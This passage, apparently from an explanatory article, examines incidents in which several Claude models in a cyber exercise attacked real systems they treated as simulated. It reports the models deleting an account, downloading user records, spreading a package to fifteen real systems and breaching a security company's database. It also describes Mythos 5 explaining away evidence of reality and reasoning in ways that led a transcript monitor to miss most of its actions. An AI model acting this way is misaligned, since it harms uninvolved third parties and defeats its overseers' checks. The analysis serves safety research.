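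Anthropic and its partner told the models that the exercise was a sealed simulation and wanted them to believe it. This was untrue, but Anthropic and its partner believed it too, whereas a developer who plants a false fact knows that it is false. Unlike Anna, the models kept receiving evidence of the real world.

The July report described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour fits what their developers intend. It said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they encountered were simulated. Anthropic's interim report of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), was more critical. It named motivated reasoning and recklessness as the main alignment failures, but did not settle how far the models had recognised that they were on the real internet.

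In September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment that withdrew part of the July account. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic's researchers read the models' chains of thought, paused the transcripts to ask the models questions, and used interpretability tools on the activations. They also edited the transcripts and reran the models from the same point to see whether different evidence changed their behaviour. The table lists each model's apparent view of its situation and the results of these replays.

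| Model | What it stated about the systems it reached | Replays with different evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company that was part of the exercise | Further evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of runs that engaged the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban in the instructions cut it to zero. |
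| Internal research model | The internet was a sealed replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped | It stopped in only 5.5% of replays. It never stopped when the company looked fictional, and always did when the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet was simulated | Signs of reality changed what it said but not what it did. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped its original plan every time. |
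| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | The researchers did not run replays for this model. |

### A mistake about permission

The reports are clearest about Opus 4.7. When asked during the run whether the company was real, it correctly said yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had permission to access the system, it wrongly said yes 75% of the time.

The model had weak reasons for its false belief. The company was reachable from the exercise and had nearly the same name as the fictional target, and the prompt had not specified which systems were in scope. But in its reasoning during replays of key moments, the model questioned the system's ownership or its own permission to attack only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked who had authorised access to a real company's system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission.

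The model should have stopped, given its own probabilities. When the researchers offered it three explanations, it assigned average probabilities of 27% to a system built for the exercise, 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. With a one in four chance of attacking an uninvolved company, going ahead makes sense only if the harm of doing so is less than three times the benefit of completing the exercise. The model downloaded user records and deleted an account. Its belief that it had permission was poorly supported, but even if the evidence had supported 75% confidence, those actions would not have been justified.

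The early version of Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake, although Anthropic has studied it less closely. It never described the environment as a simulation. When asked what it was targeting, it chose systems built for the exercise 79% of the time and real systems taking part in the exercise 21%. It also tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the evaluation software stopped it.

### Evidence that a model explains away

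The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real, and found evidence for and against. Separate copies of the model, each shown one piece of this evidence, judged 66% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, while the model had judged only 31% of them that way during the run. It reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays.

The gap was much larger for Mythos 5. Separate copies of the model judged that 79% of the outputs it had received were signs of real systems, but its reasoning during the incident clearly described them that way only 1% of the time. Anthropic takes this as evidence of biased reasoning.

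Part of the gap could be reasonable, because the separate copies had not seen the earlier context, including the statement that the environment was a simulation. That context should change how a model interprets the same output. The copies were also asked whether each output was real, while the original model often had no reason to mention the question. In 27% of cases during the incident, its reasoning did not address it.

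A calculation shows how far the prompt could excuse the model. Suppose the model starts out 99% confident that the environment is simulated, then sees something nine times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to 11 to 1, and the probability that the environment is real rises to about 8%. A second independent sign of the same strength raises that probability to 45%, and a third to 88%. If the model instead explains away each sign and returns to 99% before considering the next, the probability never rises above about 8%.

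Developers build realistic details into these exercises, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so some signs of being on the real internet deserve less weight. If each sign were only 1.2 times as likely on the real internet as in an exercise, three of them would raise the probability of being on the real internet from 1% to 1.7%. But the separate copies' judgements suggest that much of the evidence was stronger than that, and Mythos 5 never ran systematic tests to find out.

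Other results are harder to attribute to the prompt, because Mythos 5's answers changed with the passage of time and with whether they were private, and neither is evidence of a simulation. When the researchers paused the run just after the model had committed to its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in up to 88% of answers. Within about 200 more actions, this fell to around 15%, although the model had gained more evidence that the internet was real. It also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that operators would not read, in 27% of cases compared with 13%.

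### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

In one replay, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to between 1% and 2%. At 5%, going ahead is worthwhile only if harming a real third party is less than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise is good. The lower figure made going ahead easier to defend, but the model had received no new evidence about the target. Across similar exchanges, it withdrew its admission of possible harm 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions 7% of the time.

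In replays from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It may have remained confident that it was in a simulation despite what it said, or it may have treated real harm as a serious possibility in what it said but given it little weight in its choice. Its actions alone can't show which explanation is right, as with the software agent that left the folder alone.

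The unambiguous statement is more informative. It stopped the original plan in every run, although in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. By Sahbane and colleagues' behavioural definition, Mythos 5 therefore believed it was in a simulation, but a reckless agent may act on an assumption it seriously doubts.

The model's activations are weak evidence that it doubted the environment was simulated. Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. Of 234 actions for which the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning, 44 had a description indicating that the environment was real. However, the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

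A letter to Anthropic, published by the office of US Representative Casar, objects that Mythos 5 reasoned "its way past its own correct conclusion". Early in the run, the model wrote that publishing its software package on the real internet would be a real attack and not acceptable. It later decided that the internet was simulated. The transcript shows that the model considered the right answer, but not whether it stopped believing it.

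The model may also not have held one belief throughout the run. Its answers changed sharply after the software condensed its earlier transcript to save space. The second time this happened, the rate at which it acknowledged a possible real-world effect jumped from nearly zero to about 40%. We therefore can't tell from the reports what Mythos 5 believed. Its belief in the simulation, if sincere, was false and, given the accumulated evidence, unwarranted. If it had serious doubts, its confident statements misrepresented them.

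The developers prompted Mythos 5 to treat the environment as a simulation, which would have been harmless if the environment had been sealed. But they did not want a model to keep that belief regardless of what it found, and the consequences were serious. Fifteen real systems ran the package that Mythos 5 published, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's database.

The error could also have misled a safety system. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads transcripts after a run. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

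### When the belief in a simulation is true

Anthropic later built simulated versions of the incidents to test other models. In an exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only when they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

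These beliefs were more accurate than those in the original incidents, but they were a problem for the test because developers wanted to know what the models would do to real organisations. If a model acts harmfully in what it correctly recognises as a simulation, that may not predict what it would do elsewhere. But a model that acts harmfully whenever it believes it is in a simulation could do real harm if it mistakes the real internet for one.

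In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were simulated, so the model never encountered a case in training where that justification was false. Anthropic did not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in the incident, but it compared Mythos 5 with a version that had practised more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded it for stopping. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, that version scored about 2.8 on average and Mythos 5 scored about 4.1.

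Evaluators can also design tests so that less depends on what the model believes. Anthropic now advises them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a configuration error gives the model access, the claim that it has none becomes false, and a model that trusts the claim has a reason to dismiss evidence that the internet is real. The instruction not to access the internet still applies whether the model thinks the internet is real or simulated.
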